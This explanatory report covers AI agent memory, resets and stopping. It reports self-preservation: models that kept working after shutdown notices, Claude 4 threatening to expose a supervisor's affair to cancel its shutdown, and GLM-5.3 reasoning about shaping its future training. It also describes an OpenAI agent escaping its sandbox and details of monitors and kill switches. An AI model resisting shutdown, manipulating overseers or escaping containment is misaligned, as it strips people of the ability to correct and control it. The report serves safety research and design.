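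A long context can make a model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that with 200,000 tokens of context, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10%. Both models are now old, but the result shows why a safety test with short prompts may not predict how an agent behaves after working for a day.

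Long histories also make agents less competent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of tasks when each was given in isolation, but on fewer than 10% of the same tasks within a long history. The agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. Coding agents in long conversations repeated tool calls that had already failed, so a record of a failure doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid repeating it.

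Compacting earlier keeps the context short, and Wang and colleagues found that some methods kept about 90% of instructions when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long. But an agent that compacts earlier also compacts more often, and each summary may lose another rule. Frequent compaction can also hurt performance. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents using simulated everyday apps completed fewer tasks as their context limit shrank, even though they could look up the lost information again. The decline was steeper on longer tasks.

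Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users clear the context between unrelated tasks, which avoids the need for a summary. The agent has no unfinished work to carry over, and the harness can reload the standing rules at the start of a short context, where the model is most likely to follow them. The user still has to save any warning that applies beyond the finished task. The invoice agent could start with a clear context for each invoice if the manager's hold on payments to the cleaning firm were recorded in the payment system instead of the chat. An agent that spends three days on one engineering problem has no break between tasks, so it has to rely on summaries, pinned rules and permissions until it finishes.

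## Designs that start afresh for each task

Users can choose whether to clear an agent's context between tasks. Some researchers have proposed making this part of the design by building powerful AI out of systems that each do one limited job and carry nothing over to the next. No agent would then accumulate memories and plans of its own over years.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. One might translate documents, another might design machines, and others would help people develop new services. Each works on a task with limited time and resources. Developers pool the experience of many copies, train a better version and release it, so the systems need not learn while in use. Drexler contrasts this with the usual picture in writing on AI risk, in which a single agent pursues a lasting goal and rewrites itself to get better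 at it.

The safety argument is a response to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and become more capable. Drexler argues that those reasons come from goals with no end date, and that a system can be highly intelligent without such a goal. A translation system that gets credit only for the current page gains nothing by surviving until next week, and working on its survival would delay the translation.

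In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler divides a large project among several roles. If the project were building a factory, some models would propose plans and others would criticize them to help people choose one. Separate agents would then carry out small steps with budgets and schedules, while other systems checked the results. The planning models receive the goal as a prompt, so people can change the goal by changing the prompt.

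Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply similar limits to an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is far more intelligent than its users, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. In one design, the oracle must choose from a list of answers its designers consider safe. Its reward must also depend only on the next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its escape.

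If these designs work, no system makes plans that extend past its current task. Testers can check behaviour one case at a time, because nothing from earlier tasks affects the next answer. People also get repeated chances to correct mistakes, because no system is permanently in charge.

### Short memories and short-term goals

Clearing a system's memory after each task doesn't stop it from pursuing goals that extend beyond that task. Suppose an oracle can give an honest answer, which earns 1 point now and leads to ten later questions worth 1 point each, or a misleading answer, which earns nothing now but leads users to ask ten easier questions worth 2 points each. If the oracle maximizes its score on the current answer, it will be honest, since that earns 1 point rather than 0. If it maximizes its total score across all answers, it will mislead, since that earns 20 points rather than 11. Erasing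 its memory after each question doesn't change these scores.

The designers therefore have to make the goal itself short-term. Armstrong and O'Rourke can do this in theory because they assume that the oracle maximizes exactly the reward they define. Developers of language models can choose the reward, but they can't be sure that training will give the model a matching goal.

Even on paper, the reward needs careful design. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the *counterfactual oracle*, earns

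R = I × S(F, o)

F is the quantity that people want to know, such as a share price in three months, and *o* is the oracle's answer. S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest estimate, for example −(F − o)². Usually I is 0, and the designers shut the oracle down without a reward before reading its answer. Occasionally I is 1, and nobody reads the answer. Instead, an automatic system waits for the true value and calculates the score. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it has no reason to manipulate readers.

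The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For example, a company would have earned 6 if the prediction had stayed hidden, but it earned 7.8 after the oracle publicly predicted 6.

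A retry can also break this design. If people lose an answer because the variable I was 1, they may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer. If the first oracle's prediction accounts for this, it will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. The designers have to accept the lost answer and not ask that question again.

### Plans that pass through outputs and files

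A system with no memory can still affect later systems through what it leaves behind. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of designers who trust only messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would come from a safe list of 32 messages, but the combined message would be one of 1,024 that nobody has judged safe, and the two oracles could cooperate without communicating. To prevent this, the designers have to judge and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, which is possible only if they can check half an answer.

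Agents built on language models leave far more than 5 bits of information in their files, notes and emails. Memory poisoning works through this leftover information, although the experiments on it don't show agents deliberately leaving plans for their successors. An operator who wants to keep episodes separate has to reset the workspace as well as the context, or check whatever passes from one task to the next.

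Case-by-case testing has the same weakness. If a company gives its agent 1,000 kinds of task, testers can try each from a clean start. But there are a million possible sequences of two tasks, and the second task may start from files that the first has changed. A clean start makes testing much easier, but the results apply to real use only if real tasks also start clean.

### Whether useful work can start from nothing

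Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that the more powerful each service in Drexler's proposal is, the harder it is to make safe, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. For example, while writing the essay, Ngo had to remember and keep revising a general impression of Drexler's ideas, and it is hard to see how separate services could have shared that work.

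The services also need a coordinator. If the coordinator is an AI, it has to follow complicated plans for as long as they last, so its episodes might need to be arbitrarily long. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the coordinator could itself consist of limited services. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a unified one. Both see a danger that companies may remove people from the process to save time and give the whole system an open-ended goal, such as maximizing shareholder value.

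Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to Drexler that the separate systems won't accomplish anything important if they lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful. If one of them has it, he argued, then making that system safe involves the whole original problem of AI safety. Soares therefore regards the plan as an attempt to avoid the hard problem.

Drexler's approach has an answer to the first half, because it divides the work without limiting the ability of any system. A highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles. For the second half, Drexler relies on independent critics and monitors, and argues that people can readily prevent capable systems from colluding. This is convincing only if the systems are independent, and two copies of one model may share blind spots however often their contexts are cleared. Some supporters of related designs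 accept Soares's description and see these designs as a temporary way to use powerful AI before anyone can build a system that deserves permanent trust.

Abram Demski, another researcher on AI alignment, objected that a system without memory would lack the abilities that build on memory, and hesitated to call such a system general intelligence. Demski also expected customers to want personal assistants that remember them. The reply was that big software companies avoid accumulated state because it makes their products less reliable. An assistant can load the text of old conversations while the model stays the same, so people can read everything that carries over and swap in another model. Demski found this about 75% convincing as a forecast, but still doubted that testing such systems would be enough to make them safe.

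Both views have since proved partly right in commercial practice. Deployed models normally stay the same, but many agents now carry notes from one session to the next. These notes can do harm even though people can read them, as when one led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply the month-end payment settings without checking.

*AgentRewind* reports better results with a note about each failure, which suggests that long projects still need some continuity. In the open agency model, the plan and the project's records can provide it. People can inspect these and decide what the next agent receives. This review is slower than letting an agent manage its own notes, and it works only if people understand the records well enough to notice a bad plan.

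### Failures that leave no second chance

Drexler warns that if one AI agent came to dominate the world, people might have only one chance to set its goals. Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail, finding out why and trying again. This method no longer works if an agent becomes so powerful that nobody can stop or change it, because its goals at that point are final. This is the same problem as traps in learning theory, with humanity as the learner. With many limited systems, people could keep adjusting goals and designs as they discover mistakes.

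This works only if the early failures are small enough to survive. Suppose one failure in 100 is beyond recovery, and developers need to see ten failures to get the design right. The chance that at least one of the ten is beyond recovery is nearly 10%. Resetting the system after each failure doesn't change that figure. Reducing it requires limits on what the system can do in a single task.

Short episodes alone don't provide such limits. They restrict how much an agent can do in sequence, but some of the worst actions take only a moment. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one request, and a reset immediately afterwards would not have restored any data. An agent might also use one task to take over the credentials that its operator needs for the next reset.

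Limited services also do not prevent somebody else from building an unlimited agent. Ngo thinks this will eventually happen, that such an agent would overtake the services, and that global coordination is too difficult to rely on. Drexler responds that a well-prepared world with advanced AI security services need not be vulnerable to such an agent. He concedes in *The Open Agency Model*, however, that this may require human coordination that is hard to achieve.

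### Whether an agent has reason to avoid a reset

An agent's incentive to resist a reset depends on what it expects to lose. Let U be the value it expects if it carries on, P the value it expects if somebody shuts it down, and *x* the probability of a shutdown. The overall value it expects is

V = (1 − x) × U + x × P

If U is 10, P is 2 and the chance of a shutdown is 50%, V is 6. Lowering that chance to 10% raises V to 9.2, so an agent that maximizes V will reduce it if it can. If P is higher than U, the agent will try to cause the shutdown instead. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

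Under the formula, an agent's incentive to resist a reset depends on when the reset happens. If the agent's goal ends with its current task and the reset comes afterwards, U and P are equal and the agent has no reason to interfere. If somebody stops it halfway through the task, U is higher than P, even if the agent doesn't care what happens after the task. Short-term goals therefore remove the incentive to resist routine resets but not emergency stops, which operators most need to work.

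Thorstad doubts that such arguments show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. An agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of carrying on. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals, which would give the agent a reason to accept a shutdown that prevents one. A preference can also depend on a request. For example, Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. Whether AI models behave like the dog depends on their training, so we can't tell from the formula alone.

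### What agents learn from interruptions

Even an agent that does not at first object to being stopped might learn to avoid it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, someone has to stop the robot and bring it inside. The robot may learn to stay inside all the time, even though its owners want it to fetch boxes in dry weather.

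Suppose that sorting earns 4 points and a completed trip outside earns 6. Somebody interrupts half the trips, which then earn nothing, so the average trip earns 3. Whether this puts the robot off going outside depends on how it learns. Two standard methods update the estimated value of an action towards these targets:

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the situation the robot reaches, Q is its estimate of an action's value there, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Sarsa uses *a′*, the action the robot takes next, even if a person forced it to turn back. Ignoring γ, Sarsa values going outside at 3, and the robot learns to stay in. Q-learning uses the best available action, whether or not the robot took it. The robot has learned from its uninterrupted trips that fetching a box earns 6, so Q-learning values going outside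 at 6 and the robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act in the long run as though there will be none. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, while Sarsa does not. Sarsa needs only a small change to gain it, which is to update using the action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed. They also prove a similar result for an idealized learner that no real computer could run, provided that it explores enough.

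The conditions exclude many cases that matter for safety. The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from every other, so no mistake is permanent. The agent must also keep getting enough uninterrupted experience. The result applies to the long run and doesn't guarantee good behaviour along the way. The model treats an interruption as a temporary takeover, after which the agent carries on, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown.

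Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to learners that adjust their policy directly, which is how developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to language models. They also leave scheduled interruptions for later work. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it does not prepare for interruptions. If the invoice agent behaved like this, it might start a batch of payments a minute before its nightly reset.

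The theorem is about what an agent learns from being interrupted. But a language model's training text also includes descriptions of shutdowns, so the model may recognize even at its first shutdown that stopping would leave its task unfinished.

### Models that kept working

To test how models respond to shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, according to Thorstad. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

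When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that this applied even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the message gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests instead that the models were trying to finish the task and didn't know which instruction took priority. The company's interpretability team ran five versions of a similar test, with 1,000 episodes of each. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately.

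| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning partway through the task | 7% |
| Earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear priority for the shutdown, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates the model's resistance, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save its work. In a third of those failures, the model raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 episodes each.

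The last row matches what the formula for V predicts for an agent whose goal ends with its task. The fourth row is evidence against a strong desire to survive, since a model with one should have resisted replacement. However, a model that suspected a test may not have believed that anyone would replace it. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team does not claim that its wording would work in other settings.

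One of the researchers behind the Palisade experiment agrees that the resistance came largely from an urge to finish the task. People still disagree about how reassuring that is. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that seeing a shutdown as an obstacle to a goal is the reasoning that makes instrumental convergence dangerous. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning in one situation but leaves it in place for others. A defender of the post replied that working around an obstacle to the current task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gives little evidence of such a tendency. Either motive could cause the same damage when an operator urgently needs to stop an agent.

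Schlatter and colleagues found that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats this finding as a sign that an instruction is only one of the considerations a model weighs. The ambiguity explanation does not easily account for the result, because the system prompt ranks above the user's message, so moving the instruction there should have made its priority clearer.

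The result of another experiment, by Lynch and colleagues (2025), is harder to explain by unclear instructions. Claude 4 read fictional company emails which implied that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Explicit warnings in the prompt did not end such behaviour. The situation was artificial, and Thorstad thinks that evidence of this kind is too limited to show that future models would resist a shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

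All these rates come from models released in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current models would resist. They do show that a stop button should not depend on the model's agreement. As *The Law of Stop* points out, a model's output has no effect until a program executes it. An operator who can halt that program from outside doesn't need to persuade the model, as long as the agent can't access the controls.

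### Reasoning about the next round of training

A model can also consider what happens after its episode, even without saved notes. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found an example in the language model GLM-5.3. In ordinary behavioural tests, the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs and that its actions could therefore shape future models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) call this *update-aware reasoning*. They had not tried to produce it, and it appeared in tests that did not mention training or future models.

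In one kind of case, the model reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in its decision. It seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training does not change its goals. They did not find GLM-5.3 doing this.

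Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, during which the model came to think a great deal about how its developers would grade it. OpenAI has described such reasoning in one of its own models. By the end of one stage of training, the reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was being tested. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* adds that models which consider their effect on later versions sometimes describe those versions as their future selves. A model that thinks this way might have a reason to care about what happens after its task ends, even if it starts afresh each time.

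This matters for designs that start afresh because training connects the episodes. An operator can erase the context, notes and files after every task, but if developers train the next model on records of the work, each episode can still influence later ones. Drexler's proposal depends on that kind of training, since the services improve by pooling the experience of many copies. Developers could keep most real work out of the training data, which would make the next model somewhat worse, but the training tasks would still influence later episodes. Højmark and Newman therefore want outside researchers to study models throughout training and afterwards, and they urge developers who find such reasoning to disclose it.

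## Who controls an agent's stored state

When an operator clears an agent's context, other copies may remain. The developer may have kept the transcripts for training, the harness may have saved notes that nobody has read, and old checkpoints may contain both. Several parties have some control over the invoice agent's state: the manager who uses it, the company that operates it, the developers who supply the model and the harness, and the agent, which can usually change its own notes.

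In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call persistent memory a "privileged state variable" because one interaction can influence an agent long after the context of that interaction is gone. They therefore consider access to memory central to safety. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new experiments, but the experiments on poisoned memories and overbroad notes support its argument.

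### Five powers over state

Someone who needs to read an agent's memory doesn't necessarily need to change it. The table gives one reasonable way to divide the powers.

| Power | Who should hold it | Why limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Users, for what concerns them; the operator, to investigate failures; the agent, for its current task | One user's information can leak into another's work |
| Write | The agent proposes notes, and the harness decides whether to save them | A false note can mislead every later session |
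| Delete | Users, for their own data; the operator, for the rest | People could delete evidence of their own misuse |
| Restore | The operator; the agent only for its working files | A restore can bring back permissions that somebody has withdrawn |
| Stop | Anyone who is likely to notice harm | A badly timed stop can leave work half done |

The power to stop an agent should be the most widely shared, because a mistaken stop usually just delays work, while failing to stop an agent can lose the company money. A bookkeeper who notices strange payments on a Saturday should be able to stop the invoice agent without finding the manager first, but she doesn't need the power to start it again. The stop must also apply to any helper agents the agent has started. The survey by Ding and colleagues describes a protocol in which a helper's permissions expire within a fixed time after its parent agent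 stops sending regular signals. Without something like this, a helper could keep running after the operator shuts down its parent.

Few people should be able to restore an agent to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* lets the agent decide when to go back, which is reasonable when a restore affects only the files of an engineering project. But if a restore also covered permissions, the agent could use it to undo a manager's decision.

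Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the model only propose actions, while software outside it decides which to allow. A harness can treat notes the same way. When the invoice agent proposes saving the cleaning firm's new account number, the harness could refuse because the number came from an email. Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest suspending memory updates when risk builds up over a long interaction. This lets an operator avoid stopping the agent, which can keep paying known suppliers but saves nothing new while somebody investigates. Suspending updates doesn't remove a false note that the agent has already saved.

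A developer seldom needs any of these powers over one customer's agent except the power to stop it, because only the developer of a closed model can withdraw the model everywhere at once. But a developer that hosts the memory as well as the model may have all five powers in practice, and the operator then has to rely on its contract with the developer.

### Four principles for memory

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes rules for one kind of stored state. *Episodic memory* is a record of particular events that an agent took part in, as opposed to general facts. DeChant expected it to make agents better at planning and learning, and also harder to understand and control. An agent with such a memory might deceive people more effectively, keep knowledge it should not have, or learn more about its own situation. The same records could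 help people to monitor the agent and explain its actions. DeChant's four principles are meant to keep that benefit while limiting the risks:

1. Users can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add or delete memories.
3. Users can isolate the memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. AI agents cannot edit the memories.

Human memory would fail all four. It depends on many brain regions, and there is evidence that recalling a memory makes it open to change. Software can store memories in one place and read them without changing them.

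Detachable memory lets an operator run the same agent with and without its history, which is how Al-Tawaha and colleagues identified which violations were due to memory. DeChant also argues that an agent's own past may be easier to keep from it than other kinds of information. A model learns public facts in training, but it can normally learn about last Tuesday's payments only from the records. The fourth principle protects the records as evidence, since an investigator can't rely on records that the agent can edit.

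Current products largely follow the first two principles. Ding and colleagues compared the makers' public documentation and found that ChatGPT users can view, change and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or use temporary chats. Users of Microsoft's Copilot can ask what it remembers, remove items and disable memory, within limits set by their organization. Claude Code keeps its memory in files that users can open and edit, and a file's location shows whether it applies to a project, a user or a whole organization. These files come closest to the third principle, because users can move them elsewhere.

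The memory controls available to users have gaps. In ChatGPT, deleting something from memory does not delete it from the chat history, uploaded files or connected apps. Asking an assistant what it remembers is less reliable than reading the stored entries, because the model generates the answer and may leave something out. The controls also rarely show where a summary came from or which external actions it influenced.

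Products depart most from the fourth principle. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorization. Users can delete such an entry once they find it, but they have little reason to look for something they never asked the system to save.

The fourth principle would be hard to follow strictly because agents need two kinds of record. The harness can log events, such as a payment at 9:10, without the model. But a lesson such as "this supplier's invoices list the tax separately" requires interpretation, so the model has to write it. A compromise is to let the agent add notes but not change old ones, though outdated notes can then make results worse. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which memories that only grew led to worse results than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed, while revoking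 the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. The harness could keep the original notes where only people can change them, but let the agent mark them as outdated.

The harness should also record what each note permits. When memory systems merge notes, they can keep a claim but lose the restrictions on its use. Shah and Kathrotia report that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, and that storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. A model assigns the labels, and an attacker may be able to mislead it, so they are not a complete defence.

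### Conditions for a safe restore

Researchers have worked much more on giving agents memory than on restoring it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 dealt with forgetting it, and 27 offered any rollback. The share with rollback was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. The 27 include systems that restore a stored fact, systems that reverse part of an unfinished task, and systems that undo an outside effect such as a payment, so the number that can undo outside effects is almost certainly lower. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. The collection covers research and is not exhaustive, so it doesn't show how many commercial products keep backups.

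According to Ding and colleagues, a restore must not widen the agent's authority or the scope in which it may use information. Suppose that at 9:00 the invoice agent may pay bills of up to $5,000, and the harness stores this limit with the agent's notes. At 9:10 the manager lowers the limit to $500. If the operator later restores the 9:00 checkpoint, the agent can pay $5,000 again, although nobody has decided to raise the limit. Scope can widen in the same way. Suppose the agent works for two departments, and the manager bars it from using one department's salary data in its work for the other. An older checkpoint may lack this rule, so restoring it could let the agent use the data that way again.

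The simplest solution is to keep permissions out of the checkpoint. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness stores approvals where the agent can't modify them and counts how often the agent has used each one. Rolling back the agent's notes then doesn't remove the $500 limit or make a used one-time approval valid again. Ding and colleagues also describe systems that recheck an action's conditions just before carrying it out and block the action if those conditions have changed. This helps when a restored plan was legitimate at 9:00 but no longer is.

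The operator also needs to know which actions depended on the bad state. If the harness logs the notes behind each payment, a search for the false account number might return two payments, and the operator can call the bank about both. Without that record, somebody has to check every payment made since the forged email arrived. Developers currently have little incentive to keep such records. Ding and colleagues found that the leading tests of agents count an irreversible action as correct if it completes the task, even if the agent left no way to trace what the action was based on.

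### Erasing data and keeping evidence

After an agent has done harm, the people affected may want their data erased, while investigators need that data intact. Wiping the invoice agent's memory would remove both the false account number and the note that connects the payments to the forged email. The operator can copy the state before resetting the agent, as long as the law allows keeping the copy.

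In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If the cleaning firm is one self-employed person, the account number and emails are personal data. The right does not apply when, for example, a company is legally required to keep the data or needs them for a legal claim.

A deletion request also covers the copies in summaries, search indexes and later notes, but Ding and colleagues found that common methods of forgetting don't reach those copies. Some systems only make old memories less likely to come up, so the right question can still retrieve them. Another system lets the user delete a visible entry but keeps any summaries based on it.

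Checkpoints add more copies of the stored state. If the harness saves one every night and keeps it for 30 days, an entry that the operator deletes today may remain in 30 checkpoints, and restoring any of them brings it back. The operator could edit all 30, but that might damage them. It is safer to keep a list of deletions outside the checkpoints, apply it after every restore, and let the old checkpoints expire. The deleted data then stay in storage for up to 30 more days, but no restored agent uses them.

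An audit log has the opposite problem, because it is useful as evidence only if nobody can quietly change it. Many designs use *hashes*, short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. If the data change, so does the hash. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so altering one record breaks the link to the next. The strictest designs don't allow anyone to revise or remove a record. Ding and colleagues point out that fulfilling an erasure request would break this rule.

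Shah and Kathrotia's design lets an operator delete stored text and still keep a record of what the agent did. The log contains the time, the type of event and hashes of the content, while the full text is kept in a separate store with encryption or restricted access. If the operator deletes the text of the forged email, the chain of hashes remains intact. An investigator can still see that the agent saved something from an email at 9:20 and relied on it for a payment at 9:30, but can no longer read the email.

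Shah and Kathrotia suggest hiding bank account numbers in the log with keyed hashes, which depend on a secret key. An ordinary hash would not hide an eight-digit number, because a laptop could hash all 100 million possible values within minutes and look for a match. With a keyed hash, nobody can test guesses against the log if the operator later destroys the key.

However, the need to preserve evidence conflicts with the need to erase stored text. Shah and Kathrotia want operators to keep the source of every memory for as long as the memory exists, so that investigators can trace it. If the invoice agent remembers the cleaner's payment terms for five years, the operator must also keep the original email for five years. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that is no longer needed.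 An operator can follow both recommendations by deleting a memory and its source together once the memory is no longer needed, but an investigation that begins after that will find neither.

Keeping more text would not make up for missing details. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. In another test, the best of three methods identified the step that caused a failure in only 14.2% of cases.

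A company with something to hide may still control a log that the agent can't alter. Shah and Kathrotia's design does not protect against an operator who can rewrite the records. Outsiders may also be unable to see the records. After an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and breached another company, OpenAI did not send Congress the logs, according to The Next Web (2026). Representative Greg Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. If the harness sent each record to an independent party as it was created, later changes would be easy to detect, and investigators could request the records without the company's cooperation. CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has passed a bill requiring an annual third-party audit of developers' security safeguards and a report of any critical safety failure within 72 hours.

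### How quickly a developer can stop a model

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's report. The agent had been getting answers for about 12 minutes when an alert went off, and it took another three minutes for somebody on the staff to confirm having seen it. An automatic stop should then have ended the run but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

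Earlier that month, The Next Web had described OpenAI's procedure for such alerts. Responders were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this procedure applied to the training run, the agent continued for about five times as long as it should have. OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved in that run.

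In November, OpenAI described a faster system in *Control Room*. The system tracks jobs that use models on OpenAI's research computers, and it halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

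If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it until the service recovers. This design, called *failing closed*, prevents an agent from keeping itself running by disabling Control Room. However, a fault in Control Room can also interrupt all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once.

The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. If Control Room had been working on September 20 and staff had taken the full 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the agent would have been online for about 43 minutes. Almost all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so a faster switch would hardly have shortened it. Automatic stops save much more time, provided they work.

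Refusing new output also doesn't end programs that the agent has already started, and an agent can delete a database in 35 seconds. OpenAI therefore also tries to prevent such incidents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, beginning with sandboxes during research. Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

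OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that developers need to be able to "pause or roll back when needed", which here means withdrawing a model from use. Withdrawing a model doesn't repair the notes or files that its agents have changed.

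### What the rules require

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one used to select job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". An amendment postponed this requirement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

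The Act also requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Whether a company must keep a log as evidence or erase the personal data in it therefore depends partly on the GDPR.

The main federal proposals in the United States differ on who should decide when to shut down a dangerous AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July. Their bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system, and CPO Magazine reports that a developer that failed to comply could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies. A company can act faster because it knows its own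 systems, but it loses money by stopping them.

| Measure | Stopping | Restoring an agent's earlier state | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Within 35 seconds of a decision | Not part of the system's stated purpose | In use, but voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to halt high-risk systems safely | Not required | Law, with duties from December 2027 |
| California executive order | State officials are to advance a kill switch and check regularly that it works | None reported | Signed September 18, 2026; directed at officials |
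| AI Kill Switch Act | The government could order a shutdown | None reported | Bill, in committee in early September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies would hold the switch | None reported | Bill, blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |

A legal power to stop a model may also be hard to use. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch would work, because large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep running if any one part fails. The developer may not control all of these data centres.

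Only the European rule addresses the condition in which a system stops, which affects recovery. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, cutting off its output leaves some records in the old database and some in the new one. To halt safely, the harness has to let the agent finish the current step, reverse it, or at least record how far it got. A company that prepares for this will have built much of what it needs for a rollback. Otherwise, recovery depends on contracts and the choices of service providers, as PocketOS's recovery depended on Railway.
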